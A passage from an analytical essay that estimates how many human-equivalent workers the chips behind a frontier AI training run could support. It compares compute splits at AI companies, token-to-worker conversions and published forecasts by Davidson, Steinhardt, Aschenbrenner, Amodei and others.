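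However, companies will train larger models on the larger fleet, so it shouldn't be compared with the reference run, whose cluster would be only 2% of 7 million chips. Epoch notes that OpenAI's computing power has grown at roughly the same rate as the compute used for the largest training runs. If both trends continue, the training cluster will stay about the same share of the fleet.

### Most research compute goes into experiments

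OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after using more for research in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on compute for research and training, and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, other research and models that OpenAI never released.

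To estimate the cost of the final runs, Epoch listed the models OpenAI had released or announced by early 2025, allowing for a delay of a few months between training and release. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price of a chip. For the others, it estimated the FLOP used in training and converted that figure into dollars.

The $5 billion is uncertain too. It comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. They listed $1 billion for research computing, spread over several years for accounting purposes. Epoch assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion.

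Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final runs made up 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be at least about 12%. This is a lower limit because the total still includes research on those models.

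Companies that follow the leaders might need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it is generally true.

These percentages are shares of spending. Chips often sit idle during experiments when jobs fail or researchers look for bugs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

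The reference run fits this pattern. It uses 160,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 346 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $690 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is 8.5% of half of OpenAI's cloud spending in 2025.

A training run that accounts for a small share of a company's spending in a year can still use a large share of its chips while it runs. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 from about May to September 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. If its fleet grew at a constant percentage rate that year, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000, it had about 200,000 in the middle of the year. The run would then have used 20% to 50% of the fleet, and counting the whole fleet instead of the training cluster would have multiplied the number of copies by two to five, not eleven.

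Anthropic uses a larger share of its compute for research than OpenAI, judging by its October 2026 IPO prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of this, down from as much as 44% a year before. Free access took at most another 7%, leaving at least 66% for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

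Claude's work for Anthropic's staff complicates the count because it is already AI labor. Some chips in the research pool are therefore running copies now, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how many.

### The case for an even split

There is a theoretical reason to expect companies to use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion, so a year of inference used about as much compute as training one such model.

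Epoch argues that this wasn't a coincidence. A company can improve its model's answers by using more compute for training or more for each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson's rough rule is that using ten times as much of one lets a company cut the other by slightly less than a factor of ten. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it uses ten times as much for training and a tenth as much for inference, the answers are about as good, but total compute falls from 101 units to 20.

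The exact split depends on the terms of the trade. Suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^β lets a company divide inference compute by 10^α. Each 1% added to training then saves about α ÷ β percent of inference. The company gains by adding training until the extra cost equals the saving, which happens when

β × training compute = α × inference compute

training's share of the total = α ÷ (α + β)

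For example, if ten times more training allows a hundredfold cut in inference, then β is 1 and α is 2, and two-thirds of the compute should go to training. The split is more lopsided than ten to one only if α is more than ten times β or less than a tenth of it.

Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates for particular techniques give a much more even split between training and inference. Overtraining, which uses 16 times more training compute to cut inference compute fivefold, gives a training share of 37%. Making repeated attempts gives 67% when answers are easy to check and 59% when they are hard. These shares are rough because the estimates cover the full range of each technique, while the formula needs the tradeoff a company faces at its current position.

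A company that has already overtrained its models as far as its supply of text allows may be unable to cut inference further, and serving customers could come to use most of its computing power. Epoch's calculation also leaves out memory limits, the falling price of compute and mistakes about future demand. Anthropic reports that customers want more than its chips can supply, so its split between training and serving customers partly reflects how it rations a shortage.

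Experiments are a bigger problem for the theory, which treats training as a single quantity that improves the model. In 2024, OpenAI spent $500 million on final training runs and $1.8 billion on inference, so training was 22% of the two combined. If all research counts as training, its share is 74%. Both shares are within a factor of ten of an even split, as Epoch predicted, but that is too wide a range to show how many chips serve customers at any given company.

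### Whether one company could outbid the rest

A LessWrong post that opens with Davidson's and Amodei's estimates counts one training run's worth of chips for the first AI that can do virtually any professional's work. It argues against counting a larger pool because rival companies would compete for the same chips and a government project would probably keep its model on its own secure machines. It suggests multiplying the result by two or three to allow for several projects at once.

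The post also uses the even split to support its choice, reasoning that a company that uses half of its compute for training and half for inference has as much compute to run a model as it used to train it. This is true only if a single run uses the whole training half. At OpenAI, most of that half goes to experiments, so the half that serves customers is more than five times the size of the reference run's cluster.

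Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection, that a company with such a model would outbid others for most of the world's compute.

An H100 rented for $2 an hour could run about 51 copies of the reference model at 10 tokens per second, so each copy would cost about 4 cents an hour. At that price, renting all 16 million of the H100-equivalents that may have been working at the end of 2025 would cost about $280 billion a year. That is between five and six times what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, but modest compared with the wages of a large workforce. The real cost would be higher because renting on that scale would push up prices. Epoch AI reports that hourly GPU prices rose by about 30% in 2026, and it suspects that demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the main cause.

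The closest thing to a test is Anthropic's expansion, which shows that a company with enough demand can rent chips from a rival within months. As its revenue grew rapidly in 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a direct competitor. That would add about a quarter to the fleet Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Sacra estimates that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. But $5 billion of that went on short-term compute at higher prices, and revenue fell from 2.08 to 1.72 times the cost of computing.

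Other chips would be harder to get. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone has about a quarter of the total. Google and Meta also develop their own models, so they might keep their chips even if offered a high price. Cloud customers often have contracts that last for years. Anthropic's run as late as 2036, and it can't end most of the largest ones unless the supplier fails to deliver. These customers could sublet their chips, but a buyer would have to persuade each one separately.

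Byrnes's argument also depends on how far ahead the company is. If several rivals have models almost as good, each chip earns them nearly as much, so no company can easily outbid the others. The world's chips could still end up running human-level AI, but divided among several companies. That division matters little to an economist counting total AI labor. Someone worried about a single company's power, or about millions of copies with the same faults, should count the world's chips only if one company has a long lead.

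Even fast-growing companies would take time to acquire a large share of the world's computing power. In an example from Epoch, two companies together hold 20% of the total, and their combined share grows by a third each year. They would reach half in a little over three years and about 80% in five. A human-level model would probably speed this up by letting its owner pay more for chips, but the owner would still have to find them and negotiate. For the first weeks after training, the company's own chips are a more realistic upper limit than all the chips in the world.

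## How to convert tokens into human workers

At a tenth of their peak speed, the 160,000 H100s in the reference run process about 82 million tokens per second, or 7.1 trillion a day. To convert this into workers, an analyst needs to know how many tokens match one person's working day. Published estimates are based on how fast people think, the brain's computing power, or the number of tokens AI agents use on tasks that people have also done. Depending on the estimate, the chips could do the work of about 100,000 people or almost 150 million.

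### Human speed in tokens

Davidson's 10 tokens per second comes from his definition of expert-level AI on Planned Obsolescence, in which each forward pass is worth a tenth of a second of an expert's thought. He would not count many weaker copies as expert-level if they matched an expert's results only by thinking for much longer. He imagined this quality in a future GPT-6, not in GPT-4.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed in his 2024 essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness, that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. He suggested that readers compare this rate with their own inner monologue. He expected the AI chips of about 2027 to produce a trillion tokens an hour, which would match roughly 200 million people working day and night.

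Epoch AI assumes that humans think at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. The table compares this speed with ordinary typing and reading speeds.

| What a person does for eight hours | Tokens in the day | People matched by 7.1 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Types at 52 words a minute | 33,000 | 210 million |
| Thinks at 100 tokens a minute | 48,000 | 148 million |
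| Reads at 238 words a minute | 152,000 | 47 million |
| Thinks at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 30 million |
| Thinks at 10 tokens a second | 288,000 | 25 million |

The chips can match more workers if people are assumed to think more slowly, so Aschenbrenner's low speed gives six times as many workers as Davidson's. Typing speed is the least suitable of the five, because a programmer who writes fifty lines in a day has thought about far more than fifty lines.

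Every row also assumes that an AI token is worth as much as a token of human thought, and data on human speed cannot show whether that is true.

### Comparing chips with brains

An older approach skips tokens and compares the chips' computing power with the brain's. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four kinds of evidence:

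- how much arithmetic it would take to simulate the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do what the brain does
- how much arithmetic artificial systems need to do the job of one part, such as the retina or the visual cortex, scaled up to the whole brain
- the most computation the brain could do with the energy it uses, given the physical minimum for erasing a bit of information
- how much information the brain's cells can send one another

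Carlsmith gave most weight to the simulation estimates, which suggest that 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain. He thought 1e15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. He called these rough calculations on an unsettled question, and warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned toward low figures.

At a tenth of its peak, the reference cluster delivers 3.2e19 FLOP/s, equal to 32,000 human brains at 1e15 FLOP/s each. Because the chips run all day and people work about a third of it, the cluster would match 96,000 workers. It would match 9.6 million workers if a brain needed 1e13 FLOP/s, and 960 if a brain needed 1e17. At 1e21 FLOP/s per brain, the whole cluster would supply about 3% of the computation one brain needs.

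Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough with the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create. His figure does not describe how efficiently any existing model works. The brain method therefore gives the same number of workers for a model with 50 billion active parameters as for one with a trillion, although the smaller model writes 20 times as many tokens on the same chips.

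The assumption looks strange for current models when expressed in tokens. A chip delivering 1e15 FLOP/s to the reference model would generate 2,500 tokens per second, so under the brain method each worker gets 72 million tokens in eight hours. GPT-5 can finish some kinds of work with far fewer tokens.

### Epoch's count of digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI had the hardware to run. Using press reports, it estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with 480,000 of them running models for users. Those 480,000 could deliver about 1e25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, so Epoch estimated 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

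Epoch also made an estimate from usage. It estimated that ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day and assumed an average of 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for companies that use the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API) gives 20 trillion. Combining the hardware and usage estimates gave a median of about 19 trillion. As a check, Epoch noted that Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, though that total may include text the models only read.

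If each worker thinks through 240,000 tokens a day, 19 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to about 80 million workers. Epoch did not trust this number by itself, because a GPT-5 token may not be worth one human token.

It therefore used tests by METR, a nonprofit that gives AI agents software tasks and measures how long the same tasks take human experts. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, eight hours of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, or 3 to 33 times the number of tokens a person would think in that time. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by these numbers gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

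Epoch combined the two methods because the value of a token varies widely between tasks. In translation, for example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than you would expect from the time a person spends thinking. The combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers, near the middle of the range from METR's tasks alone, and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

OpenAI was using its chips to serve customers, so it could have deployed the 7 million workers only by diverting chips from those customers. Its fleet has since grown. If half of its estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents were serving models at the end of 2025, the same method would give about 13 million workers.

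Epoch says its estimate is about 500 times larger than one based on the brain's computing power, but its own numbers give a ratio of about 60. Dividing 1e25 FLOP a day by a brain's 1e15 FLOP/s over 86,400 seconds gives about 116,000 brains, compared with Epoch's 7 million workers. A ratio of 500 would require an estimate of 58 million workers, closer to the 80 million estimated from thinking speed. The comparison also counts brains as running 24 hours a day but workers as working only eight. Using eight-hour days for both gives 347,000 workers by the brain method and reduces the ratio to about 20.

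#### Counting money instead of tokens

An analyst can also use prices to convert tokens into human workers. In *Compute as People*, the pseudonymous blogger caseymilkweed uses METR's results, in which about $80 of model use did the equivalent of 13 hours of human work. That is roughly $6 per hour of human work, which caseymilkweed treats as the cost of half an hour on an H100.

The result depends heavily on the rental price of a chip. At the post's cloud price of about $12 an hour, $6 pays for half an H100-hour. At the $2 an hour in the reference run, it pays for three hours, and the reference cluster would match about 160,000 workers instead of 960,000. The true number is probably higher, because some of the $80 goes to the model company's profit instead of chips.

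The post also quotes METR's statement that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an engineer paid $143.61 an hour would. This comparison excludes failed runs.

### Why agents use so many tokens

At each step, an agent's model reads the task, everything it has written so far and whatever its tools have returned, and then writes the next action. If each step adds a tokens to the history, the total that the model reads over n steps is

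tokens read = a × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of tokens the model reads. After 50 steps that add 2,000 tokens each, the history holds 100,000 tokens, but the model has read 2.55 million in total, counting each time it reread the history.

*TokenCast* (2026) describes a task in which the model Qwen3.8-27B had to answer a question about two long technical texts and save the answer in a file. The model reached an answer in its first call, after reading about 130,000 tokens, but could not save it because a file with that name already existed. It needed five more calls to inspect the file, replace it and check the result, and each call included the long texts again. The task used 787,465 tokens, of which the model wrote only about 2,300.

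The size of this task depends on which tokens count. The agent wrote 2,300 tokens, and the chips had to process at most about 139,000 for the first time. The total was 787,000, including tokens for which the chips could reuse stored results from earlier calls. Dividing a cluster's written tokens by an agent's total tokens therefore gives far too few workers.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured this on a larger scale. They ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, mostly because it kept rereading its own history. The problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest.

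Token use also depended on the model. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the gap remained on the easier problems that every model solved. When the same model tried the same problem repeatedly, its longest run used about twice as many tokens as its shortest on average, and 30 times as many in extreme cases.

Higher spending did not reliably raise success rates, which rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off. In the expensive runs, models more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the 100 problems that no model solved than on the problems that all models solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognize when to give up.

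These results also weaken the link between human hours and tokens that the task method relies on. Engineers had estimated how long each SWE-bench problem would take a person, and models used more tokens on the longer ones on average. But the correlation was only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. About 7% of the problems estimated to take a person under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem estimated to take over an hour. An average over many tasks can still be useful, but an analyst can't assume that the number of tokens per hour of human work is the same from one job to another.

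The software around the model also affects the cost of a task. In its review of earlier research, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports that the cost of finishing the same software feature with the same model varied about 2.5-fold between agent programs. It also describes an experiment in which removing 38% of the text that tools returned raised the cost by 7%, because the agent took extra steps to recover the missing information.

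#### A check against a full working day

METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, allows a rough check on Epoch's figures. In a passage that caseymilkweed quotes, the researchers report that an eight-hour run used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens and cost $123, compared with about $1,855 for a human expert. They say that storing and reusing earlier results could make the runs much cheaper.

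According to DeepSeek's published serving rates, a machine with eight H800s read about 32,000 new tokens per second or wrote about 14,800. The reference model has 5.4 times as many active parameters as DeepSeek's V3, so each token should take about 5.4 times as long. If the chips reprocessed all 29 million input tokens, one run would take about 11 chip-hours, and the reference cluster could complete 340,000 runs a day. If stored results covered 95% of the input, a run would take a little under one chip-hour, and the cluster could complete about 4 million a day.

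Those totals are close to the range the task method gives for the same cluster. They would represent a number of workers only if each run accomplished as much as the expert did in a day, which the token counts and costs do not show.

### When models think for longer

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so the same number of copies does the work of fewer people. If an hour of human work takes 100,000 tokens, the reference cluster matches 8.9 million people. If it takes a million, the cluster matches 890,000, though the smaller workforce may be able to do tasks that the larger one can't.

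An operator can reserve long reasoning for hard problems, but a few hard problems can still use most of the tokens. If nine-tenths of the work takes 100,000 tokens per human hour and the remaining tenth takes 10 million, the average is about 1.1 million tokens per hour, and the hard tenth uses more than 90% of them. The cluster then does the work of about 810,000 people, fewer than if every hour of work took a million tokens.

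Aschenbrenner wrote that his estimate already covers longer thinking, because he counts a person as 100 tokens a minute. This is true only if the AI needs no more tokens for a job than the person's inner monologue would contain. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used 17 to 170 times that many. A later model might need fewer, but his calculation gives no reason to expect a 170-fold reduction.

#### Fewer and smarter workers at first

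Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a post from late 2024, *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, that the first systems to match top experts may be too expensive to run in large numbers. If letting a model think for longer makes it more capable, a company could reach expert performance early by using an enormous amount of compute on each task. Davidson, Karnofsky and others had estimated that tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents could run at that point. Greenblatt's illustration gives 20,000:

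$15 million of compute per hour ÷ $300 per expert hour ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 workers

The $15 million is what a leading company might spend on compute each hour in 2027, if spending triples every year from OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in 2024. Greenblatt assumes that the AI costs ten times as much as a top expert for the same work. The factor of 4 accounts for chips running all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40.

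On the same assumptions, the reference cluster does the work of about 430 people. Its 160,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, or $320,000 an hour in total, and an hour of expert work costs $3,000. At the cluster's ordinary speed, $3,000 pays for about 2.8 billion tokens, nearly 3,000 times the most GPT-5 typically used on an hour-long task in METR's tests.

Greenblatt chose the tenfold cost as an example and did not derive it from data. Whether the first expert-level systems will be that expensive depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a weaker model, and he says it would be a mistake to assume that it does so very efficiently or not at all. Tests on tasks that AI already does cheaply can't rule out his scenario, because it concerns tasks that AI can only just do.

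Greenblatt did not expect the shortage to last. GPT-4o mini, released roughly a year and a half after GPT-4, was about 100 times cheaper and perhaps as capable. If costs fell 50-fold in a year, the 20,000 workers would become a million. When a commenter asked how long this phase might last, he answered that three months or less seemed plausible.

The commenter thought such a short delay would hardly change the outcome. Greenblatt disagreed. He argued that by the time expert-level workers are cheap, the money that first bought a few of them could buy systems far more capable than any expert. A company would then have both a large workforce and a few superhuman systems.

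Another commenter objected to counting in human equivalents. An AI might be slightly better than people at slow conceptual work and ten times better at running many experiments in parallel, so a single number would not show what it could achieve. Greenblatt agreed that this is a problem for weaker systems, but he thought the number still works as a lower bound for an AI that is at least as good as top experts at everything.

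### Hours, speed, failures and checking

Copies can work around the clock, while a person on an eight-hour shift works a third of the day. Chips that run continuously can therefore do the work of three times as many people as they match at any moment, or 4.2 times as many if those people take weekends off. Epoch's method includes the factor of three, because it divides a full day's tokens by the tokens in an eight-hour shift. Aschenbrenner's estimate of 200 million does not include it, and would become about 500 million workers on eight-hour shifts. The extra hours are useful only if enough work can continue overnight without a person.

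The speed of the copies doesn't change the number of workers they equal, but it affects how long the work takes. At 10 tokens per second, a copy needs about 22 hours to write 800,000 tokens and more than nine days to write 8 million. To finish a person's day of work in eight hours, it would have to write 28 to 280 tokens per second.

Running copies faster reduces their total output. Situational Awareness cites an estimate that one copy running k² times as fast can replace k³ copies. With k equal to 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, so total output falls to a fifth. An operator with many independent tasks would therefore prefer slow copies, but faster copies may be worth the lost output for a long project in which each step depends on the last.

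**Failed attempts.** If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average, and (1 − p) ÷ p of them fail. With A tokens in a successful attempt and F in a failed one,

tokens per finished task = A + F × (1 − p) ÷ p

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reports that failed attempts use more tokens than successful ones. If a failure uses twice as many tokens and seven attempts in ten succeed, each finished task takes about 1.9 times as many tokens as a successful attempt. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, it takes 19 times as many. This calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed and that failures are reliably detected.

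Where no automatic test can detect failures, a person has to check the work. If checking takes c hours for each human-equivalent hour of AI work, W AI workers need c × W people to check them, and the net gain is W × (1 − c) workers. With six minutes of checking per hour, a million AI workers would need 100,000 people to check them and add the work of a net 900,000 workers. If checking a task takes as long as doing it, the AI adds nothing. A company could also have enough chips for a million AI workers but too few qualified people to check them, and most of the copies would sit unused.

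### Why the number covers only some tasks

The formula for failed attempts also shows why tokens can be converted into human workers only for tasks that the AI can do. As the success rate p approaches zero, the tokens needed per finished task grow without limit, so the number of workers falls to zero for any amount of computing power.

Epoch AI makes the same restriction, and METR's software tasks are a narrow sample even of office work. Agents may need more steps than a person to use ordinary desktop software. 01.me reports that on OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, the best agent succeeded about as often as people did, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. The post also suggests, without supporting measurements, that agents can produce 10 to 100 times as much code and text as a person. If both claims are right, a count based on programming tasks would greatly overstate how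 many people the same chips could replace in a job that is mostly filling in forms.

Most jobs mix tasks that AI can do with tasks it can't. If AI took over 70% of the hours in a job, a person doing only the remaining 30% could handle about 3.3 times as much work. More copies wouldn't raise output further until the AI learned to do more of the job. AI copies equivalent to a million workers would therefore displace a million people only if there were enough work the AI can do and employers could separate it from the rest.

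### The reference run as a workforce

The table applies the task method to the training cluster alone, using Epoch's range for utilization and for the tokens in a working day.

| Share of 8-bit peak | Tokens per day | Workers at 800,000 tokens per working day | Workers at 8 million tokens per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 trillion | 4.4 million | 440,000 |
| 10% | 7.1 trillion | 8.9 million | 890,000 |
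| 30% | 21 trillion | 26 million | 2.6 million |

The chips that trained the reference model could do the work of about 400,000 to 26 million people on tasks like METR's. The range is wide because the estimate of tokens in a working day varies by a factor of ten, and the estimate of utilization by a factor of six. Epoch's count of tokens per task may include only the tokens a model writes. Counting only those tokens, DeepSeek's service reached 4% of peak, because its chips also spent time processing input. At 4% of peak, the cluster would write about 2.8 trillion tokens a day, enough for 350,000 to 3.5 million workers.

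A middle case assumes that the hardware runs at 10% of peak and that each worker's day takes 2.5 million tokens, which gives about 2.8 million workers. If a day's work takes 2.5 million tokens only when the attempt succeeds, and 30% of attempts fail and use twice as many tokens, the number falls to about 1.5 million. Checking each hour of their work for six minutes would then take 150,000 people, leaving a net gain of about 1.35 million workers.

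These figures all assume a model with 200 billion active parameters, but a training run of 5e26 FLOP could probably produce a better, larger model. With 420 billion to 1 trillion active parameters, the middle estimate, before accounting for failures and checking, falls from 2.8 million workers to between 560,000 and 1.3 million, unless the stronger model also needs fewer tokens per task.

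## Why published estimates differ

In the middle case, the chips that trained the reference model could do the work of about 2.8 million people. Published estimates of how many copies or workers a developer could run range from under 8,000 to 3 trillion, mostly because analysts consider different AI systems, assume different amounts of hardware, and count the results in different units.

The estimate of 3 trillion copies comes from Davidson's 2023 report on how quickly AI might take over human work. He considered a case in which the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do almost any professional's intellectual work, takes 1e36 FLOP to train. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gives 1e36 as his median and explains that it assumes the algorithms of 2020. He supposed that the world's chips would perform 1e37 FLOP in the year the AGI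 is trained, and that developers would use a tenth of this to train it and another tenth to run copies that improve AI software. If each copy needs 1e16 FLOP/s, the second tenth is enough to run about 3 trillion copies all year. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a more cautious example of his, in which training takes 1e32 FLOP over four months and a tenth of the training chips then run copies. That gives 100 million copies.

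In *What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimated that the compute used to train a typical large model of 2030 could do 1.8 million years of work at human speed. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), repeated word for word his 2024 claim about millions of instances. The LessWrong post that favored counting one training run's worth of chips compared five methods, which gave very different answers.

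| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips counted | Cost of one copy | Speed of one copy | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | 1e30 | Training cluster | 1e14 FLOP/s | Human | Copy-years | 300 million |
| Davidson on GPT-4, 2023 | 3e25 | Training cluster | 1e13 FLOP/s | 10 tokens per second | Copies at once | 300,000 |
| Davidson on AGI, 2023 | 1e36 | A tenth of the world's compute for a year | 1e16 FLOP/s | Human | Copies for a year | 3 trillion |
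| Steinhardt, 2023 | 1e28 | Training cluster | about 1.8e14 FLOP/s at human speed | 5 times human | Human-years | 1.8 million |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Not needed | AI chips of about 2027 | Same per token as in 2024 | 100 tokens per minute | People thinking day and night | 200 million |
| Amodei, 2024 and 2026 | Not given | Training cluster | Not given | 10 to 100 times human | Copies at once | "millions" |
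| LessWrong post, 2024, for 2030 | 1.9e29 | Mostly the training cluster | Depends on the method | 13 tokens per second | AGIs at once | 7,800 to 6.1 billion |
| AI 2027, 2025, for late 2027 | Not needed | 6% of one company's chips | Set by memory bandwidth | 50 times human | Copies at once | 1 million |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Not needed | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 1e11 to 6e11 FLOP per token | Not needed | Human-equivalent workers | 7 million |
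| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Not needed | Memory chips shipping through 2027 | That of a frontier model | That of an agent | Agents at once | 33 to 171 million |

### Whether a bigger training run makes each copy cost more

Suppose a developer uses a hundred times as much training compute as before, in the same number of days. Karnofsky's method gives a hundred times as many copies, because he assumed each copy needs a fixed amount of compute. Aschenbrenner would also get a hundred times as many, because he expected the cost of a token to stay flat. Davidson's method for GPT-4 gives only ten times as many, because the Chinchilla rule makes the model ten times larger, so each copy needs ten times as much compute. Going from GPT-4 to a run of 1e30 FLOP increases compute about 50,000-fold. With that increase, the number of copies grows over 200 times more if compute per copy stays fixed than if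 it grows according to the Chinchilla rule.

Steinhardt assumed that the amount of work a model could do on its training compute grows with the square root of that compute. He started with GPT-3, whose training compute could generate about 900 billion tokens. At 500 tokens a minute, his figure for human thought, that is 3,400 years of work. He expected a training run in 2030 to use 1e28 FLOP, about 33,000 times as much as GPT-3's. Multiplying by the square root of that increase, about 180, gives 620,000 years. He then multiplied by four because GPT-3 had trained on too little text for its size, and got 2.5 million years.

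He then considered what would happen if good text ran out. In the worst case, developers would have only eight times as much of it as was used to train GPT-3, and the total would grow eightfold instead of 180-fold. If models wrote their own training text, the total would grow about 300-fold, because writing and filtering that text adds to the compute used in training. He settled on 1.8 million years, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. The Chinchilla formula alone gives 2.1 million years for the same run.

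Steinhardt describes 1.8 million copies each doing a year's work in 2.4 months. The training chips could do this only if training also took 2.4 months. Elsewhere he allows for a training run of up to 1.2 years, and the chips used for a run that long could support only 1.5 million copies at human speed.

Steinhardt thought Karnofsky's estimate was somewhat high. They used similar figures for the computing power each copy needs, 1.8e14 FLOP/s for Steinhardt and 1e14 FLOP/s for Karnofsky, but Karnofsky's training run was 100 times larger, at 1e30 FLOP rather than 1e28. Under the square-root rule, a model trained with 100 times more compute needs 10 times more to run, or about 1.8e15 FLOP/s per copy. Steinhardt therefore expected Karnofsky's 1e30 FLOP to provide around 18 million years of work, compared with the 300 million years implied by the inputs in the Cold Takes post.

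Aschenbrenner argued that better algorithms would offset the growth in model size. He expected about half of the progress in training, measured in powers of ten, to come from more computing power and half from better algorithms. If each contributes a factor of 100, the training run is equivalent to one with 10,000 times as much computing power as before. The Chinchilla rule then makes the model 100 times larger, but he supposed that better algorithms would also cut the computing power needed to run a model of a given size by a factor of 100. Each token would take the same computing power as before, so all the extra chips could run more copies.

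This reasoning works only if improvements in training efficiency carry over fully to inference. Suppose a new algorithm reaches the old quality with a hundredth of the training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the developer would train a model ten times smaller on ten times less text, so generating each token would take only ten times less compute. That is ten times more compute per token than if the full hundredfold gain had carried over, which is Davidson's result. To close the gap, developers would need another tenfold improvement that helps inference alone.

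Aschenbrenner expected many improvements of that kind and cited falling prices as evidence. By 2024, OpenAI charged less for GPT-4 than it had charged for GPT-3 at its release, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price. The compute needed per token does seem to have stayed roughly flat since GPT-4. Unconfirmed reports give GPT-4 1.76 trillion parameters, of which perhaps a tenth, or 176 billion, are active for each token. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters. But GPT-5 was not OpenAI's largest training run, so the comparison can't show how much compute a token would need if a company put all its extra compute into a larger model.

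### How fast each copy runs

Amodei gives no training compute or model size for his "millions of instances." He says only that the number matches the clusters he expects by about 2027. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he based the speed of 10 to 100 times human on a model reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in about 20. He added that larger models run more slowly and newer chips run faster, and that the two effects had roughly canceled out so far.

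If a page has 500 words, writing it in 20 seconds takes about 33 tokens per second, which is about 29 times typing speed but only four times the thinking speed that Steinhardt and Epoch use. At 33 tokens per second, the reference cluster could run at most about 2.5 million copies of a model with 200 billion active parameters, so the claim of millions holds up. At 100 times thinking speed, or more than 800 tokens per second, its whole output would be enough for only about 100,000 copies, and H100s probably couldn't run a large model that fast.

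In the 2026 essay, Amodei also imagines a country of 50 million geniuses that takes ten mental steps for each one of ours. He offers this as an analogy and does not calculate the computing power it would need. Taken literally, the analogy would require about 4.2 billion tokens per second, roughly 51 times what the reference cluster produces. That would take about 8 million H100s, slightly more than the 7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI would have at the end of 2026 if its fleet grows fourfold.

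AI 2027 started from memory bandwidth. The forecasters expected the leading company to design its own inference chips, each with 100 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 and 200 times its bandwidth. They then calculated two extremes for 1,000 of these chips running a model with 10 trillion parameters.

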